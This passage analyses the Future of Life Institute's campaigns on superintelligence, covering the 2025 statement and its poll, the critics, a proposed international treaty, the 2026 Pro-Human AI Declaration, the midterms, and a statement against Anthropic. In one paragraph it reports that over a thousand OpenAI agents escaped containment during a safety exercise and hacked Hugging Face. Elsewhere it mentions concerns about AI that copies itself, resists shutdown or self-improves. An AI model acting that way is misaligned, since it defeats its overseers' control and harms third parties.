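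Public buy-in is even harder to define. Governments could measure it with opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in parliament, in one country or in all of them. Companies could also try to create it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or people would be angry and not let it build the technology.

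The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats the demand but changes "will" to "can". In the copy on *Say No To Reckless AI*, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' signature page, scientists must agree that development "can be done safely and controllably". They might well agree that a careful team can build superintelligence safely and still doubt that the companies now racing will do so. "Will" is therefore stricter, because it covers the developers' conduct as well as the technique. FLI may not have intended the difference.

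### The model: the Statement on AI Risk

FLI took the one-sentence form from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Its signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center has since renamed it the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

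Hundreds of experts signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates also signed, as did Congressman Ted Lieu, who later wanted someone to show him a specific danger. Pranksters had added Gates's and Altman's names to the pause letter, but both men signed this text themselves.

The executives could sign because signing did not commit them to anything specific. They could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and keep training larger models, as all three companies did. FLI's 2025 statement was also short, but it included a demand.

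| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Organiser | FLI | Center for AI Safety | FLI |
| Length | Several paragraphs | 22 words | 30 words |
| Demand | Stop training the largest models | Treat extinction as a global priority | Prohibit development |
| Threshold | More powerful than GPT-4 | None | Superintelligence |
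| Duration | At least six months | None | Until scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Who should act | AI labs, or governments if labs refuse | Nobody named | Nobody named, though only governments can prohibit |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* also places the 2025 text between the other two. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, signed both short statements but refused to sign the pause letter, and he now thinks the letter did lasting damage. He writes that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about future AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023. Reporters, including those at The Decoder, brought up the letter's failure again when the 2025 statement launched.

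FLI seems to have lost some signers over the new demand. Its announcements of the 2025 statement name no current head of a leading AI company. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI in 2023, signed all three texts.

### Common knowledge

The stated aim of the 2025 text is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety used the same phrase in 2023, explaining that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

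The term comes from philosophy and game theory, where a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers at a company each think the race is reckless but assume the other nine disagree. Nobody wants to be the only one to object, so all ten keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as proof that they disagree. Telling each of them privately about the others would help a little. A public list works better because each researcher sees the names and knows that colleagues have seen them too, so nobody has to object alone.

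This explains why FLI did not need a detailed policy, and why it wanted signers from opposing camps, since an unexpected name is more informative. Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended the statement's lack of detail by arguing that people first establish that they care and can then work out plans.

Some evidence suggests that Americans are in the position the theory describes. In the poll that FLI published with the statement, 64 per cent did not want companies to develop superhuman AI under current conditions, and 67 per cent expected somebody to develop it anyway. People who think an outcome is inevitable have little reason to speak against it. But the pollster did not ask what respondents thought other people believed, so the poll can't show whether they underestimated how many agreed with them.

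The signers also agree on less than the list suggests. Bengio wrote in the launch release about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far" and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it "completely unnecessary". The statement's conditions let people who want superintelligence later sign alongside people who never want it. The list makes their shared opposition to building it now common knowledge.

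### Signers and signature counts

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on launch day. They included the AI scientists Hinton, Bengio and Russell; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's expert on AI. By the end of the month, FLI counted eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress among the signers. At the launch, it also listed Beatrice Fihn as a laureate, although the 2017 Peace Prize went to the anti-nuclear-weapons campaign she led.

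The Future of Life Institute newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nobody from OpenAI had signed the pause letter at its launch, so this was a small gain in support inside the companies. The headline slightly overstates the total, which the newsletter gives as "almost 65,000".

| Date | Signatures | Source |
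|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, launch | More than 700 | AFP |
| 22 October 2025, later that day | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Late October 2025 | 32,214 | Mowshowitz |
| Late October 2025 | Over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| End of October 2025 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| February and June 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, main website |
| July 2026 | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, statement website |

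FLI's main website therefore gave nearly twice the number that the statement's own site showed a month later. The larger figure was the same in February and June, so it was not a live count. It may include names that FLI had not checked, but FLI does not explain it, so the smaller figure of 71,390 is safer to use. FLI says it confirms each published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a team member review the entry. These are sensible precautions after the false names of 2023.

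The lower figure is still more than twice the total for the pause letter, and more than twice the 34,378 signatures that the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page lists for the 2015 weapons letter. But about nine in ten of the new statement's signatures came in the first ten days, drawn by news coverage, and only some 6,400 were added over the following eight months or so.

The 71,390 signatories include 5,000 who signed the same text on a petition page run by Ekō, an online campaigning group. A forum user called plex, who shared links to both FLI's and Ekō's pages on launch day, thought that Ekō made fewer checks and gave signers more privacy. Another user advised people who wanted their names to be public to use FLI's page. Anonymous signatures add to the total but do little for common knowledge, because nobody can learn from them that a particular colleague or politician agrees.

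### The poll

FLI commissioned the poll from the firm Bryson Gillette and released it with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents answered online, through text messages and a survey panel, and the firm weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error of 2.2 percentage points covers chance variation in who took part, but not the effect of question wording.

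The wording probably mattered, because few Americans had thought much about superintelligence. Respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that its supporters promise "enormous benefits" and its critics warn of "extreme risks". They then rated six benefits and six risks, a fairly balanced set. Solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI for 67 per cent of respondents, and the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to for 66 per cent. The results show what people thought after reading a short briefing, which may differ from what they thought before it.

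Three figures from the poll appear in FLI's publicity, and they come from different questions.

- **64 per cent** do not want superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the parts: 30 per cent think nobody should ever develop it, and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Transformer discloses that FLI is a donor to its publisher.
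- **73 per cent** support "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI. Only 12 per cent oppose strong regulation.
- **5 per cent** think that companies should develop the technology "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls this support for the status quo.

In the launch release, Tegmark inverted the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because the 95 per cent includes everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including people who were unsure and people who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The latter group and the 5 per cent together make up the 16 per cent whom the pollster calls "bought in". Another 16 per cent were ambiguous. Tegmark could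 reply that normal business is not a race, but people who did not ask for a race did not necessarily object to one. A fair summary is that opponents of development under current conditions outnumbered supporters by four to one.

The 5 per cent also depends heavily on how the pollster asked the question. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents could support several approaches at once, and 39 per cent of those who knew least about AI supported "unrestricted development". That group was 15 per cent of the sample, so these supporters alone made up about 6 per cent of all adults, more than FLI's figure for the whole country. Many of them presumably supported heavy regulation as well. These answers suggest that opinions were still unsettled and that the same survey could have supported a different headline.

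FLI has a stronger case against the idea that opposition comes from ignorance. Among people who scored highly on a test of what current AI can do, 72 per cent opposed superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. However, frequent users and self-described experts were more open to letting technology companies decide.

Other pollsters have found the same general attitude. In April 2025, 69 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that members of both parties hold this view. Neither result concerns a ban on superintelligence, so the evidence for FLI's figure of 64 per cent still comes mainly from its own poll.

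The survey also gives a rough starting point for measuring public buy-in. By the pollster's "bought in" measure, it stood at 16 per cent. If scientists confirmed that superhuman AI was safe, the 34 per cent who were waiting for that should in principle join that group, bringing buy-in to about half the country, with 30 per cent still opposed. FLI did not specify whether half would count as "strong".

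### Is it a ban?

Russell denied that the demand was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, could well cause human extinction. In this view, the statement resembles the rules for medicines, which aren't considered a ban even though nobody may sell a medicine until a regulator has seen evidence that it is safe.

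FLI did not follow Russell's wording. Tegmark said in the same release that experts "want to ban it", and the campaign's ready-made social media posts on *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence* also use the word "ban". Russell's comparison fits the demand for scientific consensus reasonably well. But a drug company can develop and test a medicine before applying to sell it, knows which regulator will decide, and does not have to show that the public wants the product.

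Some critics thought that no technology could satisfy the conditions. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post asked whether any ever had, listing fire, the printing press, cars and television, and suspected the conditions were "an excuse to just stomp on" AI more or less for ever. People did come to accept cars and television, so the examples are not all fair, but they accepted them after using them. A ban on development would prevent anyone from getting used to superintelligence, so public opinion would have to change through experience with weaker systems or trust in scientists.

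Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangers. The word "consensus" allows this standard, since scientists can agree that a risk is small enough without proof that it is zero.

Critics also object that a ban would give up enormous benefits. Signers usually answer that specialised AI tools can help to cure diseases without superintelligence. That answer does not cover benefits that only a system far better than human scientists could bring. Signers have to accept a delay in those benefits, which is easier to defend for signers who want superintelligence eventually than for those who call it unnecessary.

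### The argument over vagueness

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI earlier in 2025, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any concrete policy behind it "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, once superintelligence becomes technically possible, somebody will build it unless worldwide coordination stops everyone, and he feared that the organisation in charge of that coordination would have almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

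Krishnan's version is the weaker of the two. Mowshowitz pointed out that Krishnan had also said he did not expect superintelligence soon, and a ban on something far away would stop very little now. Mowshowitz replied to Ball that there were other choices besides unchecked world power and a headlong race, and that Ball hadn't explained why the race was better. Another participant in the discussion argued that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power.

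Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, in which reformers called for a ban without having to define "child" or "labour" first. Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out. He is right, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, but nobody can inspect a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Still, the analogy justifies agreeing on a principle before the details, and Ball's objection concerns the later step of carrying out a ban.

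Ball added that he would have stayed silent if the text had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was more bothered by the condition he paraphrased as "until proven safe," because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball. The disagreement shows that one short sentence can describe very different policies. Mowshowitz thought that any reasonable version would hardly affect AI development for the next few years, while the most detailed plan for a ban would stop large training runs at once.

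### What a prohibition would take

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes what the prohibition in FLI's statement could look like in practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They presented the paper at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but the plan is not the association's.

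Their agreement has five main parts:

1. **A coalition.** The United States and China lead it, sit on its governing council, and attract or pressure other countries to join.
2. **Limits on training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
3. **Control of chips.** Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, a specialised AI chip, must keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
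4. **Limits on research.** Scientists may not work on methods that bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Specialised work such as self-driving cars may continue.
5. **Enforcement.** Members begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and can escalate to other ways of disrupting a forbidden project.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one as large as GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities will appear, and a ban has to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model.

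The limits on research address a weakness that Tegmark had noticed in any cap on computation. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods mean that each year a given ability takes only a third as many operations as the year before. After three years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what took 27 × 10^24 at the start, more than GPT-4 used. Without limits on research, the authorities would have to keep lowering the cap until they were monitoring ordinary home computers.

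They accept the objection that China would catch up if the United States stopped alone, and estimate that the nearest Chinese company would do so in about six months. A deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. They conclude that the agreement must cover everyone and that each side must be able to check the other independently. They argue that both governments would want this if they understood the danger, since a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten both. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed FLI's statement, made a similar case, citing the two presidents' 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. That agreement is a weak precedent because neither side had to give up anything it was racing to build.

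Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. In September 2026 President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

They also concede much of Ball's point about power. Their agreement would centralise AI infrastructure and monitor researchers, and they admit that a government could abuse this. They think the present course is worse, because a company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument is more convincing to someone who expects superintelligence soon than to someone who thinks it is decades away, who would be accepting surveillance now to guard against a distant threat.

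The plan makes FLI's demand for scientific consensus somewhat more specific. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving AI control problems for several years and had agreed on which methods worked. The plan says this might take decades. It sets no condition about public buy-in and leaves the decision to world leaders, so even this long paper does not explain how to measure public buy-in.

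### The companies' answer

The researchers at the leading companies who signed did not speak for their employers. A month before the launch, Altman had said superintelligence might arrive within five years, and OpenAI did not change course. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model might already qualify as artificial general intelligence.

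That month Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, asking for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests went further than the sentence they had signed in 2023 but fell far short of a prohibition. They were responding to an attack that summer, more recent than FLI's statement, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the same attack when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, a stricter position than FLI's call for a conditional ban.

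Aguirre welcomed the briefing but wanted more. He called for licences that companies would need both before developing a system and before releasing it, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human direction. The halt is easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector could check whether a laboratory is using this method without having to measure how capable the resulting system is.

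No leading company is known to have dropped its plans because of the statement, and FLI's own publications suggest that the race continued. On 18 November 2026, FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused Anthropic, the top company in FLI's own safety ranking, of pursuing the capability that Aguirre wanted to halt.

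## Coalitions beyond scientists: the Pro-Human AI Declaration and mass campaigning

In 2015 FLI asked AI researchers to speak against autonomous weapons. By 2026 it was asking actors, teachers, evangelical leaders and television viewers in Iowa to speak against the companies that build frontier AI. FLI hoped lawmakers would find a movement with supporters in both parties harder to ignore than scientists. The November 2026 midterm elections were an early test of that idea, and the results only partly supported it.

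### From experts to organisations

FLI first looked for signers with technical authority. It recruited researchers in 2015, company founders in 2017, and both for the 2018 pledge. The pause letter still relied on experts, though Andrew Yang and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it too. A prince, actors and political commentators also signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Nearly all of these people signed only as individuals. In 2026 FLI sought support from organisations with their own members, offices and lobbyists.

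FLI had not needed to build a coalition beyond scientists in its campaign against autonomous weapons, because the Stop Killer Robots coalition already included NGOs and needed more scientists. On frontier AI, FLI had support from scientists but too little from other groups.

Public opinion was another reason for FLI to look beyond scientists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups had produced a stream of people who went to work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Unions and family groups know more about these higher-ranked worries than FLI's scientists, who were best placed to talk about extinction.

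### Bannon and Rice on one list

After the 2025 launch, the Future of Life Institute asked in its newsletter who would have predicted "Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signing the same open letter". American lawmakers tend to associate a new issue with one party, which gives members of the other a reason to vote against it whatever its merits. AI is harder to associate with either party when Trump's former strategist and Obama's former national security adviser sign the same letter. A Republican senator who backs a safety bill can also mention Bannon when a colleague calls it a liberal project, and a Democrat can mention Rice. Both risk annoying their own followers by signing, so other people can infer that they mean it.

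Neither of them holds office, however, and they would probably design very different regulators.

The newsletter also quoted a forecast that "a political realignment is happening right before our eyes". Its evidence was a poll in which nearly 70 per cent of voters, Republicans included, thought oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. The poll is good evidence that voters agree across party lines, but only an election can show whether they are changing how they vote because of AI, as a realignment would require.

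Experts can tell lawmakers that a danger is real, but unions and churches bring large, organized memberships. A teachers' union has members in nearly every district, endorses candidates, and can refuse in contract talks to accept a tool it considers harmful. Unions can also strike, as SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, did in 2023, partly over AI copies of performers. Churches meet every week and reach conservatives who may distrust both unions and professors.

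These endorsements are often narrower than they sound. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute is the technology arm of the main American union federation, and its support is not a vote by the federation's unions. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, personally endorsed the 2026 declaration, but his association is not among the listed organisations.

### The meeting in New Orleans

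FLI wrote the pause letter itself and asked others to sign, but it invited future endorsers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration to help draft it. About 90 political, community and intellectual leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and they learned the full guest list only on entering the room, according to AIChief (2026), summarising a report in The Verge. The attendees included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive strategists. AIChief puts the meeting in early January, but the document version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* carries the dates 26 to 28 January.

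The secrecy presumably helped, because a union official who might have declined to attend with a prominent MAGA commentator did not see a guest list beforehand.

Hardin (2026) writes in FLI's launch release of 4 March, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, that the coalition drafted the declaration in several workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify it. Hardin doesn't name the drafters, so it is hard to tell how much the guests in New Orleans changed the text.

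The finished text has 33 principles under five headings.

| Heading | Principles | Some of the demands |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | Prohibit superintelligence for now; require an off-switch; no systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight for AI companies |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots before release; labels on AI-made content; no designs that addict users |
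| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; a right to delete personal data, including from training sets |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; duties of loyalty for AI used in medicine, law and finance |

The Pro-Human AI Declaration included something for nearly every partner. Family groups got a "right to grow" for children, churches got a guarantee of religious practice, and critics of big business on the left and right got a ban on bailouts. FLI got a prohibition on superintelligence, which was one of the declaration's 33 principles.

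One clause of the Pro-Human AI Declaration is stricter than anything in FLI's 2025 statement. It would bar AI systems designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve", with no condition for lifting the rule, whereas the ban on superintelligence would end once scientists and the public are satisfied. Other clauses seem legally incomplete. For example, executives would face criminal penalties over "prohibited child-targeted systems", but the declaration doesn't list which systems are prohibited.

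The declaration omits lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of FLI's first campaign. Its phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over those weapons, yet the only weapons it covers are weapons of mass destruction, which it bars AI from controlling. Russell has long argued that swarms of small drones belong in that category, but few people would read the clause that way. FLI might well have lost some conservative endorsers if it had included a demand about the military.

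### Who endorsed it

The list of organisations begins with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, followed by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers. SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America, Common Cause and Public Citizen also endorsed the declaration. The individuals listed include Bannon, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Bengio, Russell and the economist Daron Acemoğlu.

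The list is less impressive further down. Many of its more than 200 entries are tiny firms, including a travel website and a maker of guitar parts, and several organisations appear twice. It also includes ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode and other groups that already campaigned on AI risk, as well as FLI itself and the Windfall Trust, which began as an FLI project. At least 19 of the individual endorsers give FLI as their affiliation. The evidence of breadth comes from perhaps two dozen established organisations near the top, which are still an unusual collection.

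FLI polled 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, after the coalition had settled the text and before anyone outside had seen it. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, according to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, got 83 per cent. Sixty-nine per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. The second figure is more useful, because few people will argue against human control when a pollster presents the choice that way. The 69 per cent is slightly higher than the 64 per cent who opposed superhuman AI under current conditions in FLI's 2025 poll, but the questions differed too much to show a trend.

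### A million signatures

FLI also wanted the general public to sign the declaration, and the organisers turned to Ekō, the campaigning group that had collected some signatures for the 2025 Superintelligence Statement. According to Ekō's page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the coalition asked it to help build the largest public campaign on AI in history. By September 2026 more than a million people had reportedly signed, and the headline of a Scripps News report, *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026), put support higher. Even the lower figure is about 14 times the 71,390 signatures on the Superintelligence Statement.

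The two totals measure different things, because most people who reached Ekō's pages saw much less than the 33 principles. Visitors to Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) endorse five short lines such as "Keep Humans in Charge". On another page, the campaign site Stop the Race to Replace Humans, they are asked to agree that AI should serve humanity and that powerful companies should be accountable. Neither text mentions superintelligence. A third version prints the preamble and the first seven principles, including the prohibition, above the signature form. If Ekō adds the signers of all three together, the million people counted support a general sentiment about AI, and we can't tell how many of them want to ban anything.

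Ekō also wrote its own appeal, which attacks "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" for treating the world as a laboratory. But Musk gave FLI its first large donation and signed its best-known letters, and Richard Branson, another billionaire, endorsed the declaration. Partners in broad coalitions often promote the common text to their own audiences in terms that other partners would avoid. This brings in signers, but a lawmaker who receives the petition will struggle to work out what they all agreed to.

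Ekō promised to deliver the signatures to policymakers and company executives as a "political mandate". A million people could amount to a mandate if they were concentrated where a legislator needs votes, but Ekō accepts signers from all over the world, and most of them can't vote for any particular lawmaker. Its form asks for a name, an email address and a country.

### Protect What's Human

On 9 February 2026, between the New Orleans meeting and the declaration's public launch, FLI also started an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, described it as an $8 million blitz, while Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote more cautiously that FLI "could spend up to" that amount. The full $8 million would be about one and a half times what FLI spent on all its policy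 research, outreach and advocacy in 2024.

The advertisements ran first in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI chose states that were considering new AI laws, and all five were electing a senator that November. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that FLI was spending $1.2 million in North Carolina on television, streaming and online advertisements to persuade state lawmakers that they were running out of time. FLI believed that lawmakers disagreed with their voters on AI and would change their positions once voters noticed the disagreement.

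One advertisement, "Hands", praises the people who built America by hand and argues that no machine can be proud of its labour or raise a child to be good. The quoted script mentions neither rogue AI nor extinction. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, spoke for the campaign about children. Aguirre called the campaign pro-human rather than anti-technology. The Future of Life Institute had spent three years warning about systems nobody could control, so this was a large change of subject. It closely follows what the Seismic Foundation had found people care about.

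A viewer who worries about jobs may want retraining money or a tax on automation, neither of which would slow the race to superintelligence. FLI is betting that people who come to distrust AI companies for one reason will support limits on them for another. That may be right, since a law that gives regulators real power over AI companies could serve several purposes. But the campaign could also produce a good law on children's chatbots and nothing on frontier AI. In an early example of state action on chatbots, Florida's Republican governor told state agencies in March to work with FLI on harmful AI companions.

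Later in the year, FLI brought the coalition together in Washington for the one-day Pro-Human Assembly. FLI says more than 650 leaders and advocates attended, about seven times as many as in New Orleans.

### The midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Kleinman said on behalf of FLI that Americans in "both ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley.

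Some results support him. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). A network of political action committees with money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lost every competitive general-election race it entered. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, as Newton (2026) notes in *The AI backlash needs a plan*. Newton sees anger at Big Tech as a strong factor in the vote, alongside prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran.

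Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the issue of AI did not seem to decide many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. FLI helps to fund Hashim's publisher, so he had no obvious motive to play the issue down.

The polls gave very different results because the pollsters asked different kinds of question. Before the election, the New York Times and Siena let voters name their most important issue in their own words, and *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 per cent chose AI or data centres. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. People can sincerely agree that an issue matters when a pollster raises it, even if they wouldn't think of it on their own. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter,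 adds that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war than cited AI.

Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of Public First, a network that spent money supporting candidates from both parties who favoured AI safety rules. The Democrats it backed won, but the Republicans mostly lost, in Texas, Alabama and Florida, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, those Republicans should have done better. Gage concludes that the safety groups' strategy of backing Republicans did not succeed in 2026. The Democrats also won in states such as Kansas and South Carolina, which were not among the first five for FLI's advertisements.

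The Democratic wave can't explain every race. Guardrails Alliance, a committee with money from AI workers and the teachers' union that endorsed the declaration, spent against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, and he lost. But the result of a single House race has many local causes.

The election gave FLI a friendlier Congress but not the realignment it had forecast. The clearest popular victories concerned data centres, which do not appear in the declaration's 33 principles.

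### Naming one company

FLI's letters before 2026 addressed the whole industry. On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, aimed at that company alone. The signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it. They also say it used its safety reputation to appeal to investors and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

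FLI did not organise the statement, but Tegmark, Aguirre and FLI's head of government affairs, Jason Van Beek, signed it, and FLI issued its own announcement the same day. FLI quotes a line about the need to "curb Anthropic's political influence" that is not in the published text, so it may have been working from an earlier draft.

Anthropic was an odd target in one way, since FLI ranks it first in its own Index. Tegmark answered that Anthropic's leaders "wear two faces", warning of extinction in public and telling investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage. FLI's best evidence is Anthropic's filing for the share sale, in which the company disclosed that its Claude models write over 90 per cent of their own code and that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. FLI's own claims are less careful. Its announcement opens with the claim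 that experts agree self-improving AI could kill millions of people, and a few paragraphs later Aguirre raises this to billions. FLI provides no survey of experts for either figure.

The statement also takes a side in a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing the technology, and others want the most responsible developer to stay ahead because they think somebody will build it anyway. Hiscott and Hendrycks had described this debate eight days before Hendrycks, the Center's director, signed the attack on Anthropic. Supporters of the second view can use FLI's own 2023 argument for a joint pause against FLI. Aguirre now wanted Anthropic to stop its drive for self-improvement immediately and also to push for laws binding its competitors. If Anthropic stopped before those laws passed, the lead would go to companies with lower grades in FLI's Index.

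FLI could reply that a company that calls the danger this serious should not wait for others. There is also a tactical argument that shame works best on a company that presents itself as responsible, and that an identical statement about xAI would have embarrassed nobody there. But other companies may learn to make no safety claims at all, because the company that made the most drew the criticism.

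Opposition to Anthropic attracted people who agree on little else. Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, signed, as did a co-founder of Musk's xAI and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against many of the ideas behind AI safety work. Another signer, Tim Estes, chairs Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage describes as a pro-AI group. It spent money on Republican Senate candidates in three of the states where FLI had advertised for regulation. Some of these signers probably object to Anthropic because it wants more rules, while FLI objects that Anthropic wants too few.

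### The price of breadth

The declaration is general enough for nearly everyone to sign, but it leaves the hard choices for later. The nonprofit Project Liberty Institute endorsed it but added a note, which FLI printed, that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they become policy. Those are among the provisions most likely to cost companies money. Principles such as "Shared Prosperity" and "Genuine Value Creation" are so general that an AI company could endorse them. For unions, the declaration calls for democratic support before AI transforms work, but it does not mention collective bargaining or notice before layoffs.

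The coalition has eased an old dispute. Critics of the pause letter, including Gebru and Bender, complained that FLI gave more attention to imagined dangers than to present ones. Much of the declaration concerns present dangers, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a well-known critic of the big technology companies, endorsed it. FLI has also begun signing statements written by others. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is a labour-led letter about discrimination and workers' rights, and FLI signed it after Congress had received it. Signing was still a concession, since the letter asks for things FLI had rarely campaigned on.

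Relations with AI developers have probably got worse. FLI had been proud that researchers from Anthropic signed the 2025 statement, but it has now told the public that their employer is the guiltiest in the industry. Figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss FLI's work as doomerism that would hand the AI race to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Bannon's signature did not stop a Republican White House from making this charge, which suggests his name provides limited political cover. It could also have put off people on the left, though Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America also signed.

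FLI has a particular reason to be careful about far-right partners. When the magazine Expo revealed the grant offer to Nya Dagbladet's foundation, its English headline didn't name FLI but called it an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit run by MIT professor". FLI's famous connections, which usually help it get attention, made the embarrassment worse.

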